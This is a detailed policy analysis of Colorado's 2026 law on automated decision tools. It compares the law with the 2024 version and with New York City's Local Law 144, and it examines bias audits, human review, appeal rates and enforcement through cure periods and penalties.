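The notice also addresses one of the critics' older complaints. Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law* (2025), a paper written to defend the 2024 law, objected that people "often are unaware that AI plays any role" in decisions about them. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* lists the Colorado AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado and Towards Justice among the group's partners on that paper. People who do not know that software ranked them have little reason to ask what data it used. A notice can change that if they read it, and there is evidence from other places on how often such notices work.

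### What the individual has to do

Travis Hall, state director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the Denver Post that the 2024 law required companies to make sure that systems were free of risk before using them. The new law, he said, "puts it more on the individual," who learns that a company uses such a system and gets some ability to correct a bad decision.

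The individual's tasks have not grown much, though. Under the 2024 law, a rejected applicant would also have had to point out wrong data and file an appeal, but the company would have had to examine its system whether or not anyone complained. Without that duty, the applicant's effort becomes the main safeguard instead of a backup.

A notice works reasonably well for mistakes that the applicant can recognize, such as a wrong date or another person's eviction, but badly for a tool that treats one group worse than another, because no single applicant can see the difference in treatment.

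### A gap that no single rejection letter reveals

Suppose an employer in Denver uses a tool to score 1,000 job applications. The tool gives extra points for a recent degree, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above a cutoff.

| | Applicants under 40 | Applicants 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 |
| Got an interview | 120 | 40 |
| Got a rejection letter | 480 | 360 |
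| Selection rate | 20% | 10% |

Older applicants are half as likely as younger ones to get an interview. If the tool were equally likely to pass both groups, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Anyone with the totals can find the gap by dividing each group's interviews by its number of applicants.

A 52-year-old can learn almost nothing from a rejection letter about how the tool treats age, because nine in ten older applicants received one and so did eight in ten younger applicants. Comparing results with friends does not help much either, since five older friends would all be rejected about 59% of the time and five younger friends about 33% of the time.

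The right to correction does not help here, because the tool has the correct date for the applicant's degree. The law does not require the employer to change how many points the tool awards for it.

Human review might help the 52-year-old, since a reviewer who reads the whole résumé could decide that it deserves an interview, but it would do little for older applicants as a group. At the younger applicants' selection rate, 80 older applicants would have got interviews instead of 40, so 40 of them missed out on an interview because of the gap. If one in 20 rejected applicants in each age group requested a review, the reviewers would see 42 applications, 18 of them from older people. On average, only two would come from those 40. The law does not require anyone to compare the outcomes of these reviews by age.

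An impact assessment could find the problem earlier. Before relying on the tool, the employer could run it on last year's applications, compare the rates, and discover that the points for a recent degree explain most of the difference. It could then check whether the job requires a recent degree. The gap may be lawful if so. Otherwise, the employer could remove the points, which would help all older applicants, including those who would never have requested a review. Rosenblat argues that assessments can prevent bias in this way before it affects someone who needs a loan or medical care.

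### Whether the 2024 law required this calculation

The 2024 law did not guarantee an assessment as good as the one in the example. It required deployers to analyze known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, but only as far as the information was reasonably known or available to them. Deployers also had to list any metrics they used to evaluate the system's performance, but the law did not name a metric or require them to compare selection rates. A careless employer could have written that the vendor had tested the tool and reported no problems.

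The yearly review would have been harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. A deployer had to make sure that its system was not causing discrimination, which is hardly possible without comparing results for different groups. The attorney general could also have written rules on what assessments must contain, which might have included numbers. The statute did not expressly require a deployer to finish its first assessment before the first decision, but waiting would have been hard to reconcile with the duty of reasonable care.

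Even a conscientious employer might have struggled to find the gap. Many employers do not know their applicants' race or disability status, and some do not know their ages. Small applicant pools also make a gap hard to detect. With 30 younger and 20 older applicants, the same selection rates would produce six interviews and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A vendor with hundreds of customers can detect a gap more easily by pooling their results. The 2024 law required vendors to document how they had evaluated their tools for discrimination before offering them.

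The 2026 law makes vendors disclose only the risks they know about, which gives them a reason not to test their tools, since they must tell customers about any risk they find. The 2024 law also covered reasonably foreseeable risks, so a vendor could not avoid the duty by not testing. In The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), Representative Javier Mabrey complains about "black boxes" and says that developers and deployers sometimes do not know how their own technology works. In such cases, a vendor may be unaware of a risk and so unable to disclose it.

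The claim that nobody has to look for bias is therefore mostly right about this law, but not about Colorado law as a whole, because insurers remain subject to the state's separate rules on algorithmic discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). Employers, landlords and most lenders have no comparable duty under the 2026 law.

### The case against mandatory assessments

Rodriguez told the Denver Post that venture capitalists and start-ups objected most to the assessments, because small companies would find them harder to complete than large ones would. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Amazon and OpenAI, also urged Colorado to drop its audit requirements, according to Bloomberg Government.

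The divisions in the table cost almost nothing to do. Most of the expense would have come from collecting data about applicants, documenting each system, paying for legal advice and repeating the work every year. Rosenblat, who sympathized with smaller companies, said assessments "might be burdensome, but that doesn't mean they're not good."

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also criticized the 2024 law for presuming that companies had used reasonable care if they completed the required steps. EFF called this an "evidentiary thumb on the scale" that might impede the enforcement of civil rights. The presumption would have applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, not in a worker's own discrimination case. In the attorney general's cases, though, it could have helped a company that had completed the steps but used a biased tool.

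Rodriguez privately tried to put assessments back into the 2026 bill as a compromise, with some legal protection for companies that completed them, but gave up when this threatened the agreement among the interest groups. California's civil rights rules similarly let an employer accused of discrimination through AI cite its audits in its defense. Some lawyers call this a "backdoor mandate," Bloomberg Government reported. A Connecticut bill also allowed audits as a defense without requiring them. Colorado's 2026 law neither requires audits nor expressly rewards companies for doing them.

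### Transparency instead of removing bias

Jim Samuel, an associate professor at Rutgers University who works on AI and data science, defended the new approach on principle. He told the Denver Post that no AI system can be perfect because people are biased, so data will always contain bias, and that changing the data to remove it would have unintended consequences. He therefore prefers to give consumers transparency and education, and to have rules ready to protect them when discrimination is discovered.

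Samuel is right that attempts to remove bias can backfire. The Denver employer could lower the cutoff for older applicants until it selected 20% of each group, but it would then be judging people by their age. The US Justice Department made a related argument, that the 2024 law "obligates AI developers and deployers to discriminate," The Colorado Sun reported.

None of this is an argument against measuring bias. The 2024 law required reasonable care, not a perfect system, and an employer that finds a gap can drop an irrelevant criterion without treating anyone differently because of age. Samuel's own position also depends on discrimination being discovered. In the example, that requires comparing the two groups, and the people who receive the notices do not have the numbers to do that.

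Samuel also said that someone whose credit application fails needs an explanation, which federal law already provides for. *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (Woodruff, 2026) quotes a press statement in which Rodriguez said that people who lose a home or job this way "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision." The 2026 law does not clearly entitle them to know those criteria.

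Transparency and testing can also go together. If companies published annual audit results, a rejected applicant could learn, for example, that a tool passes older people at half the rate of younger ones. Oduro's proposal for yearly audits and reports would be a step toward this. The 2024 law, however, kept the assessments that companies gave the attorney general out of public records.

### What discrimination law can still do

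Defenders of the new law can also reply that discrimination remains illegal. Under the 2026 law, complying with its requirements is no defense to breaking another law. Both developers and deployers can be liable, and a contract generally cannot make one pay for the other's discriminatory acts.

Potential liability gives companies a reason to test their tools even though no rule requires it. A vendor whose scoring tool excludes older applicants at 300 employers could face claims involving all of them, and it cannot simply make its customers bear the cost. That risk may matter more to a large vendor than an assessment the attorney general might never request.

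But a company that tests its tool creates a record that a plaintiff may later use against it, which may persuade some companies not to test. The 52-year-old might get the employer's totals through a lawsuit but has little reason to start one without them. The required records are of limited help because they have to show that the employer complied with the new law, which does not require it to compare age groups.

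The "reckoning" Klein expects could still happen if workers' lawyers or advocacy groups see that many complaints involve the same tool. The notices and disclosures make such a pattern easier to spot. But by then the tool may have turned people away for years, whereas an assessment is meant to find the problem at the start.

### A first step, compared with what

The labor movement both criticized and welcomed the law. Four days after Dougherty told the House committee that the bill did not properly protect workers, lawmakers passed it and the AFL-CIO's legislative director, Kjersten Forseth, called it "a good first step." Forseth was speaking for the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology (PART), a coalition of labor and consumer groups that includes the AFL-CIO, and said PART was encouraged that there was now a path to hold developers accountable when their technology discriminates.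 Dougherty had said something similar when the bill appeared on May 1.

The two positions are compatible, because a group can think a law inadequate and still prefer it to the likely alternatives. The AFL-CIO had not insisted on keeping the 2024 law unchanged. Colorado AFL-CIO's *AI Special Session 2025* (2025) describes how the federation and about 50 other organizations proposed simplifying that law through the AI Sunshine Act, which failed after opposition from Google, Amazon and business groups.

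Hall defended the new law as a stage in a longer process: "It's not nothing, and it is a little bit like - crawl, walk, run." Hall said the 2024 law was walking and Colorado was "going back a little bit to a crawl" while still moving forward. Bacon told the House that the bill was not a leap but "a hop."

Whether Colorado is moving forward or back depends on whether the 2026 law is compared with the 2024 law or with the rules actually in force before it. The 2026 law requires less of companies than the 2024 law would have, but the 2024 law never took effect, so no Colorado employer ever had to carry out its assessments. For someone who applies for a job in January 2027, the notice, the disclosure and the chance of a review are all new.

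Dougherty also warned that the law should not be "a model for other states." Bloomberg Government's report suggests that other states were already turning from audit requirements to disclosure, encouraged by pressure from the technology industry and by the White House's efforts to override state AI laws.

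## What experience elsewhere says about notices and human review

Most state laws that rely on disclosure are too new to have results. Jennifer Betts, a lawyer who advises employers on AI, told Bloomberg Government in May 2026 that legislatures had "coalesced around this idea" that the best way to protect people is to tell them about the tools. Connecticut's bill was then still waiting for the governor's signature. Illinois already had a notice law for employment, and its regulators had just proposed detailed rules. By June 16 they had postponed work on those rules, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

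New York City has a longer record, having enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers to tell applicants about hiring software and to have the software audited for bias. New York's experience is relevant to Colorado because the state's 2026 law relies on notices and the law's critics object to the loss of the assessments.

### The duties in Local Law 144

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion only if:

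- an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year;
- the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website;
- candidates who live in the city have had at least ten business days' notice, which must include the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess.

A candidate can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects and where the data come from. The law gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation, to correct their data or to human review. The notice must let candidates request an alternative selection process, but the employer generally does not have to offer one.

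The audit mostly compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied to get the selection rate, then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. In the city's own example, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%), so the ratio for Black men is 0.806. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

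In the city's example, Native American women are the only combination of race and sex with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, and the city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The reason is that one selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. Selecting one more of the 17 would have raised theirs to 0.90. But the exclusion also means that the results can omit the smallest groups.

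The audits must cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. The Denver tool in the earlier example passed older applicants at half the rate of younger ones. A New York audit would not have to report the resulting impact ratio of 0.5 for age.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. Under city guidance, employers need not act on an audit's results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4, change nothing and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might be breaking anti-discrimination law. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

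The city's rules also cover fewer tools than Colorado's law will. They apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. New York's law would not apply to a retailer that gives an interview 40% of the weight and a tool's score and a skills test 30% each. Colorado's 2026 law probably would, because a score with that much weight is more than a trivial factor and will change some outcomes.

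### What researchers found on employers' websites

In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After also checking with the employers, the researchers had audits from 18 of them and notices from 13. Eleven had published both, so only 20 of the 391 had published at least one.

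These numbers do not give a violation rate. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It may send its notices by email, which the students would not have received because they did not apply for any jobs. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are required to. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

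Some employers probably had audits and kept them private. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, if not most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. An employer's lawyers might well advise against posting an audit, because a discrimination case built on it could cost more than the theoretical maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

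The students also struggled to find the notices and audits that had been posted. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. None of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. This is a bad sign for Colorado's public notices, although a prominent link beside the application form should be easier to find than a document somewhere on a company's website.

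A year later there were more audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the published audits they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, posted by 31 organizations, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

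In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure from the earlier study, because an audit with a dozen or more ratios counts toward the 53% even if only one of them is low.

The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the group selected most often has a rate of 50%. The published ratio is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.9. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

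Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the unlikely worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question, the ratio would have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases. If those people had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

Some audits could not have detected bias. The city allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real applications, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the results did not measure how the tool treats people.

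### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and for the first two years it mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga added that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post and a weak source, reports two complaints in two years.

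The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 through June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one call in which the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

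The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. All 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so they had made some effort to comply. The review did not cover the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts audits under the law and so benefits from stricter enforcement. By their account, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

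The department has since changed course. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. Levine's plan for regulating AI emphasizes existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

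The law firm WilmerHale now advises clients to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. That is some evidence that a more active regulator can get employers' attention without a change in the law. But the compliance studies and the Comptroller's audit all cover the period before Levine arrived.

### Why the audits fared no better than the notices

Colorado's critics can point to New York as evidence that employers do not reliably post notices and applicants do not find them. But few employers posted audits either. In the Cornell sample, 5% had posted an audit and 3% a notice. A defender of the 2026 law could fairly say that New York's audit mandate produced few audits, many of them poor, and hardly any enforcement.

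For both duties, employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them and published the documents on their own websites instead of in a public register, and the city rarely checked.

Colorado's 2026 law also leaves that first judgment about coverage to the employer. Cody Barela, a technology lawyer in Denver, told Bloomberg Government that makers of hiring tools might try to avoid some of the duties by saying their products only organize applications. The 2024 law set a lower threshold but would also have left employers to apply it. Whether Colorado employers take the new law more seriously than New York employers took Local Law 144 will depend a good deal on how actively the attorney general enforces it.

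New York's experience is weaker evidence about the duty of care in Colorado's 2024 law, because Local Law 144 has no such duty. Under that duty, a Colorado employer that discovered an impact ratio of 0.4 could not legally have ignored any unlawful discrimination behind it. In other respects the 2024 law required less than New York does, since employers could have assessed their own tools without using a set metric or publishing the results. Critics who want the assessments back have to explain why employers would have done them more carefully than New York's employers did their audits. Their best answer is the duty of care, but no court or regulator ever applied it.

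The audits, though flawed, gave the public information that a notice does not contain. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected included a ratio low enough to deserve further investigation. Rejected applicants in Colorado will not receive such a ratio.

The law also led some employers to stop using the tools, even though the city had brought no enforcement actions, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used its tools for jobs elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Business groups can count this against the law. Applicants benefit only if the recruiters who took over the screening are fairer than the software was.

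### People tend to follow a biased recommendation

Colorado's 2026 law, unlike New York's, offers human review of the decision. Experiments on how people use AI recommendations give some idea of how useful that review is.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, ranging from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. The experiment compared how often participants chose equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. They sometimes worked alone and sometimes saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was either neutral or biased to varying degrees toward candidates of a particular race.

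The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they worked alone or with a neutral AI system. When they worked with a biased system, they favored the same candidates as the system up to 90% of the time.

HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that people who worked with a moderately biased system came to prefer whichever group of candidates it recommended, white or non-white. The participants' own prejudices are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

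The biased systems were simulations, but real ones can be biased too. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, summarizes an earlier test by Wilson and Caliskan of such models screening résumés. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of cases and never favored names associated with Black men over those associated with white men.

Preparation helped a little. When participants took a test of their unconscious associations before screening résumés, they were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job. But some participants who considered the AI system's recommendations poor or unimportant were still influenced by them in certain conditions.

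Professionals may not do better. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

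### How Colorado's reviewer differs from the people in the experiments

The participants in the Washington experiment met part of Colorado's standard for meaningful human review. They had the résumés and were free to ignore the recommendations, but they still followed a biased system.

Wilson and colleagues had people choose among equally good candidates, where a recommendation is likely to matter most. Under Colorado's 2026 law, however, a reviewer will usually reconsider one rejected person, who has asked for the review and may have found a mistake. For the accountant in Pueblo, the reviewer only has to compare the résumé, which shows continuous employment, with the three-year gap the tool inferred.

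The experiments are more relevant to the 52-year-old in Denver. The tool has made no factual error in that case. The reviewer sees a respectable résumé and a low score, and has no obvious reason to distrust the score. The reviewer would have to notice that the tool gives points for a recent degree and ask whether the job requires one. A reviewer who understands the main factors has a better chance of noticing this than the participants in Washington had of noticing a racial pattern. No published experiment appears to have tested a reviewer who meets every part of Colorado's definition.

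The law forbids reviewers from defaulting to the tool's output, but it will also be hard to tell whether they are doing so. A reviewer who agrees with the tool in nine cases out of ten may be following it blindly, or the tool may be right that often. People can be influenced by a recommendation while believing they made up their own minds.

The simplest precaution would be to have reviewers read the application and form an opinion before they see the score, since the participants who had no AI recommendation chose evenly. The 2026 law does not require this, but the attorney general's standards for reviewers could encourage it.

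In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and colleagues called for financial support for AI impact assessments and for rules that cover unintentional as well as intentional harm. They did not conclude that better reviewers would be enough. Their findings support Colorado's critics on this point, because if reviewers tend to repeat a tool's bias, someone has to look for the bias in the tool.

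### How many people appeal, and how many win

Barela told Bloomberg Government that a large business with thousands of applicants might not be able to give every rejected candidate a human review. If applicants behave like people with health insurance, few would ask for one, so the business would seldom have to provide one.

KFF, a health-policy research organization, found that people with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers denied in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials. KFF also found that in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal insurance program for older Americans, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance that year. Insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part.

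Disputes over credit reports also succeed fairly often. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, researchers helped about 1,000 people check their reports. About a quarter found and disputed an error that might affect their credit, and roughly four in five of those who filed disputes got their reports changed in some way. Because these people had help, the study is a better guide to how often disputes succeed than to how often people file them.

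If software wrongly denies 1,000 qualified people a job, the number who get a corrected decision is 1,000 times the share who ask for review times the share of those who win. The bottom row keeps the appeal rate from Medicare Advantage but assumes that reviewers uphold the tool's decision nine times in ten.

| Rates used | People who ask for review | People who get a corrected decision |
|---|---|---|
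| HealthCare.gov plans, 2023 | fewer than 10 | about 4 at most |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 117 | about 96 |
| Medicare Advantage appeals, but reviewers reverse one in ten | 117 | about 12 |

Even in the best of these cases, about 900 of the 1,000 people get no correction. Better reviewers could raise the bottom row from 12 corrections to 96, but they cannot help people who do not ask for a review. With perfect reviewers, the appeal rate for HealthCare.gov plans would still produce fewer than ten corrections.

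These are rough estimates. The insurance figures cover all denials, including correct ones, and people with a good case may be more likely both to appeal and to win. For hiring, the lower figures seem more realistic. A patient often has a doctor who can write the appeal, and a medical bill can still be paid months later. A job applicant usually has no such help, and the employer may have hired someone else by the time the review ends. Many applicants will prefer to spend the time on another application.

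Colorado's 30-day disclosure may raise the number of requests for review, because it reaches applicants after the rejection, when they have a reason to care about the right to review. But health insurers must also tell people about their appeal rights when they deny a claim, and nearly all denials in HealthCare.gov plans still go unchallenged.

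## Who can enforce the law, and the 60 days to fix a violation

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's 2026 law. New York's hiring law also depended on a single office, and it had little effect while that city department waited for complaints. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Labor groups argue that these limits leave companies with little to fear. Businesses reply that a company that makes an honest mistake under a new law should get a chance to correct it before being punished.

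### From a complaint to a lawsuit

A violation of the 2026 law counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against cheating customers. The attorney general normally shares enforcement of that act with district attorneys, and the act also has a section on private lawsuits, as the contents list in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-113* shows. But the 2026 law does not allow district attorneys or private individuals, such as rejected applicants, to bring cases over violations of its own rules.

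The text published by the Colorado General Assembly lays out the procedure:

1. The attorney general decides whether the company could still cure the violation. If so, the company gets a notice of violation.
2. The company has 60 days from the day it receives the notice. If it does not cure the violation in that time, the attorney general may sue.
3. The attorney general may skip the cure period after finding, and being able to demonstrate, that the company violated the law knowingly, or if the company did so repeatedly.
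4. If a violation comes to light during a case that is already under way, the court may treat a cure within 60 days of written notice as a reason for a lower penalty.

The law does not define "cure," "knowingly" or "repeatedly," and a good deal depends on all three.

The right to cure expires on January 1, 2030. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, it depends on the date of the lawsuit, not the date of the violation, so a company that breaks the law in December 2029 cannot count on having 60 days to fix the violation. After that date, the attorney general may still warn companies first but will not have to.

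Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report to lawmakers every year how many cases the office has filed, how many cure periods it has offered, and how many of those periods ended without the company fixing the violation. These figures would help lawmakers judge whether the cure period works. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the right to cure and expires with it, so lawmakers can expect only two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

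The first enforcement case may also have to wait for a federal court to rule. The legislature's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026) describes an order of April 27, 2026, in xAI's lawsuit. The order barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law, or any law amending it, until the state had finished its rules and the court had ruled.

### How the cure period shrank

The March draft from the governor's working group, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026), was more generous to companies. It gave them 90 days to fix a violation, with no date when that allowance would end, and made the same exception for knowing or repeated violations.

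Rodriguez objected to making the right permanent. Colorado Newsline reported that he compared the draft's version to a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and argued that by 2030 the people who build this technology should know whether they are giving a disclosure. The shorter period and the expiry date were the most significant changes to the draft. They carried some risk because the bill's support rested on a negotiated deal. At the same hearing, Adam Fox, a member of the working group from the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, warned that changes the group had not agreed to could upset the balance.

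One member, Adam Burrows of the venture capital firm Range Ventures, was unhappy with the expiry date. He said in The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) that he was comfortable with the bill apart from the cure language. He argued that a start-up founded two years later may not know which disclosures apply to it and should have the same right to cure as any other business. The article also reports that the group left the right to cure out of its draft because members could not agree on it. But the draft does contain one, so members may have disagreed about an end date.

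In one respect, the enacted law is easier on companies than the draft. Under the draft, a company that cured a violation in time would have escaped penalties, but the attorney general could still have asked a court for an order to prevent future violations. Armstrong and Vivek still listed this power on May 6, when the bill was in the Senate, but the enacted text omits it. The law allows a suit only if the company "fails to cure," unless an exception applies, so a company that fixes a violation in time probably faces neither a penalty nor a court order. The company also no longer has to give the attorney general a written description of the fix.

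### What 100 missing disclosures could cost

Suppose a lender in Fort Collins uses a scoring tool and turns down 100 applicants in February 2027. It sends each applicant the letter that federal credit law requires, assuming this is enough. The letters give the reasons for the refusal but do not mention the tool or the right to human review. Colorado accepts a federal letter only if it also contains what the state law requires, so the lender has violated the 2026 law.

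The penalty section of the Consumer Protection Act, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and treats each consumer or transaction involved as a separate violation. One faulty form letter sent to 100 people could therefore bring a penalty of up to $2 million (100 × $20,000).

| What the lender did | Maximum penalty, suit before 2030 | Maximum penalty, suit from 2030 |
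|---|---|---|
| Made an honest mistake and cured it within 60 days of the notice | $0 | $2 million |
| Made an honest mistake and did not cure it | $2 million | $2 million |
| Left out the disclosures knowingly | $2 million | $2 million |

The table applies only if the attorney general considers the violation curable and does not treat it as repeated. A lender that knowingly violates the law loses its right to a cure period, but the maximum penalty stays the same.

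The limit is $50,000 for each violation against an "elderly person." If 20 of the 100 applicants were elderly, the maximum would be $2.6 million. If the lender had also failed to post the general notice required before a decision, it would have broken a second provision for the same 100 people, and the attorney general could argue for twice as much. A 2019 law raised the ordinary limit from $2,000 and the limit for elderly victims from $10,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protection Act*. Under the old limits, the 100 letters could have cost the lender at most $200,000 if none of the applicants were elderly.

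A court can order much less than the maximum. Whatever the lender pays goes to the state's general fund, and the applicants get none of it.

A cure does not help applicants much either. If the lender receives the notice on July 1 and mails corrected letters by August 30, it owes nothing. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt then learns about the right to a review six months after the refusal, well past the law's 30-day deadline. By then, the house they wanted to buy has probably been sold. It is also unclear whether a late letter can cure a missed deadline, and the law leaves that decision to the attorney general.

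If each letter is a separate violation, the lender has violated the law 100 times, and the attorney general could argue that it did so "repeatedly" and has lost its right to cure, all because of one bad template. On that reading, hardly any large company would get a cure period. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the attorney general to specify that "knowing" and "repeated" refer to "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance rather than isolated errors." Even that definition would not settle the lender's case, because a template sent to every rejected applicant is arguably both an isolated error and a systemic one.

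### Whether companies still have a reason to comply

The Colorado AFL-CIO and several other organizations asked the sponsors to remove the right to cure. They argued that it leaves the state unable to hold bad actors accountable, The Sum & Substance reported.

That is too strong for companies that break the law deliberately, since they have no right to a cure period if the attorney general can prove that they knew. The argument works better for companies that never find out what the law requires. Suppose compliance would cost the Fort Collins lender $30,000 a year and the attorney general has a 5% chance of noticing a violation. Without a cure period, the lender would risk an expected penalty of up to $100,000 (5% of $2 million), so complying is cheaper unless courts usually order far less than the maximum. With a cure period, the expected penalty is zero as long as the lender fixes the problem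 when the notice arrives. A lender that asks a lawyer may be worse off, because the lawyer's answer could turn an innocent violation into a knowing one.

The 2024 law had no 60-day notice, but it offered a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves, through user feedback, testing or an internal review, if they otherwise followed a recognized standard for managing AI risk. That gave companies a reason to look for their own violations, whereas under the 2026 law they can wait for the attorney general to find them.

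The business argument is strongest in the law's first year or two. The rules were still a draft two months before the law's start date, and a lender could easily misjudge what a federal letter covers. Letting a company fix a violation also gets the missing information to applicants sooner than a lawsuit would. Burrows's argument about later start-ups is weaker. New companies have to learn tax and employment law without a special grace period, and by 2030 they will have several years of rules and examples to consult. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Attorney General Phil Weiser leaves office in January 2027 and the promise does not bind his successor.

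The number of violations the office finds may matter more than the length of the cure period. Lawmakers gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year to pay for 0.4 of a full-time position, and Armstrong and Vivek expected the rulemaking to take up that time. They budgeted nothing for the following year. Their estimate assumes that companies will obey the law, few new cases will reach the courts, and the department will handle any investigations alongside its other consumer complaints.

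Those complaints are also an unreliable guide, because applicants who never learn that software was involved will not complain about a missing letter. Companies that disclose nothing may therefore attract fewer complaints than those that disclose badly.

### The case for private lawsuits

Representative Javier Mabrey told The Colorado Sun that people who think an AI system has wronged them should be able to sue without depending on the attorney general. Before the final House vote, he said he was disappointed that consumers and workers could not sue developers or deployers under the bill, according to The Sum & Substance.

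Private suits would ease the staff shortage. Lawyers who can earn fees from such cases would have a reason to check company websites for missing notices, and damages would go to the applicants instead of the state. But private suits would also make small mistakes expensive. A broken link on one web page could bring claims from thousands of applicants, most of whom the mistake hadn't harmed.

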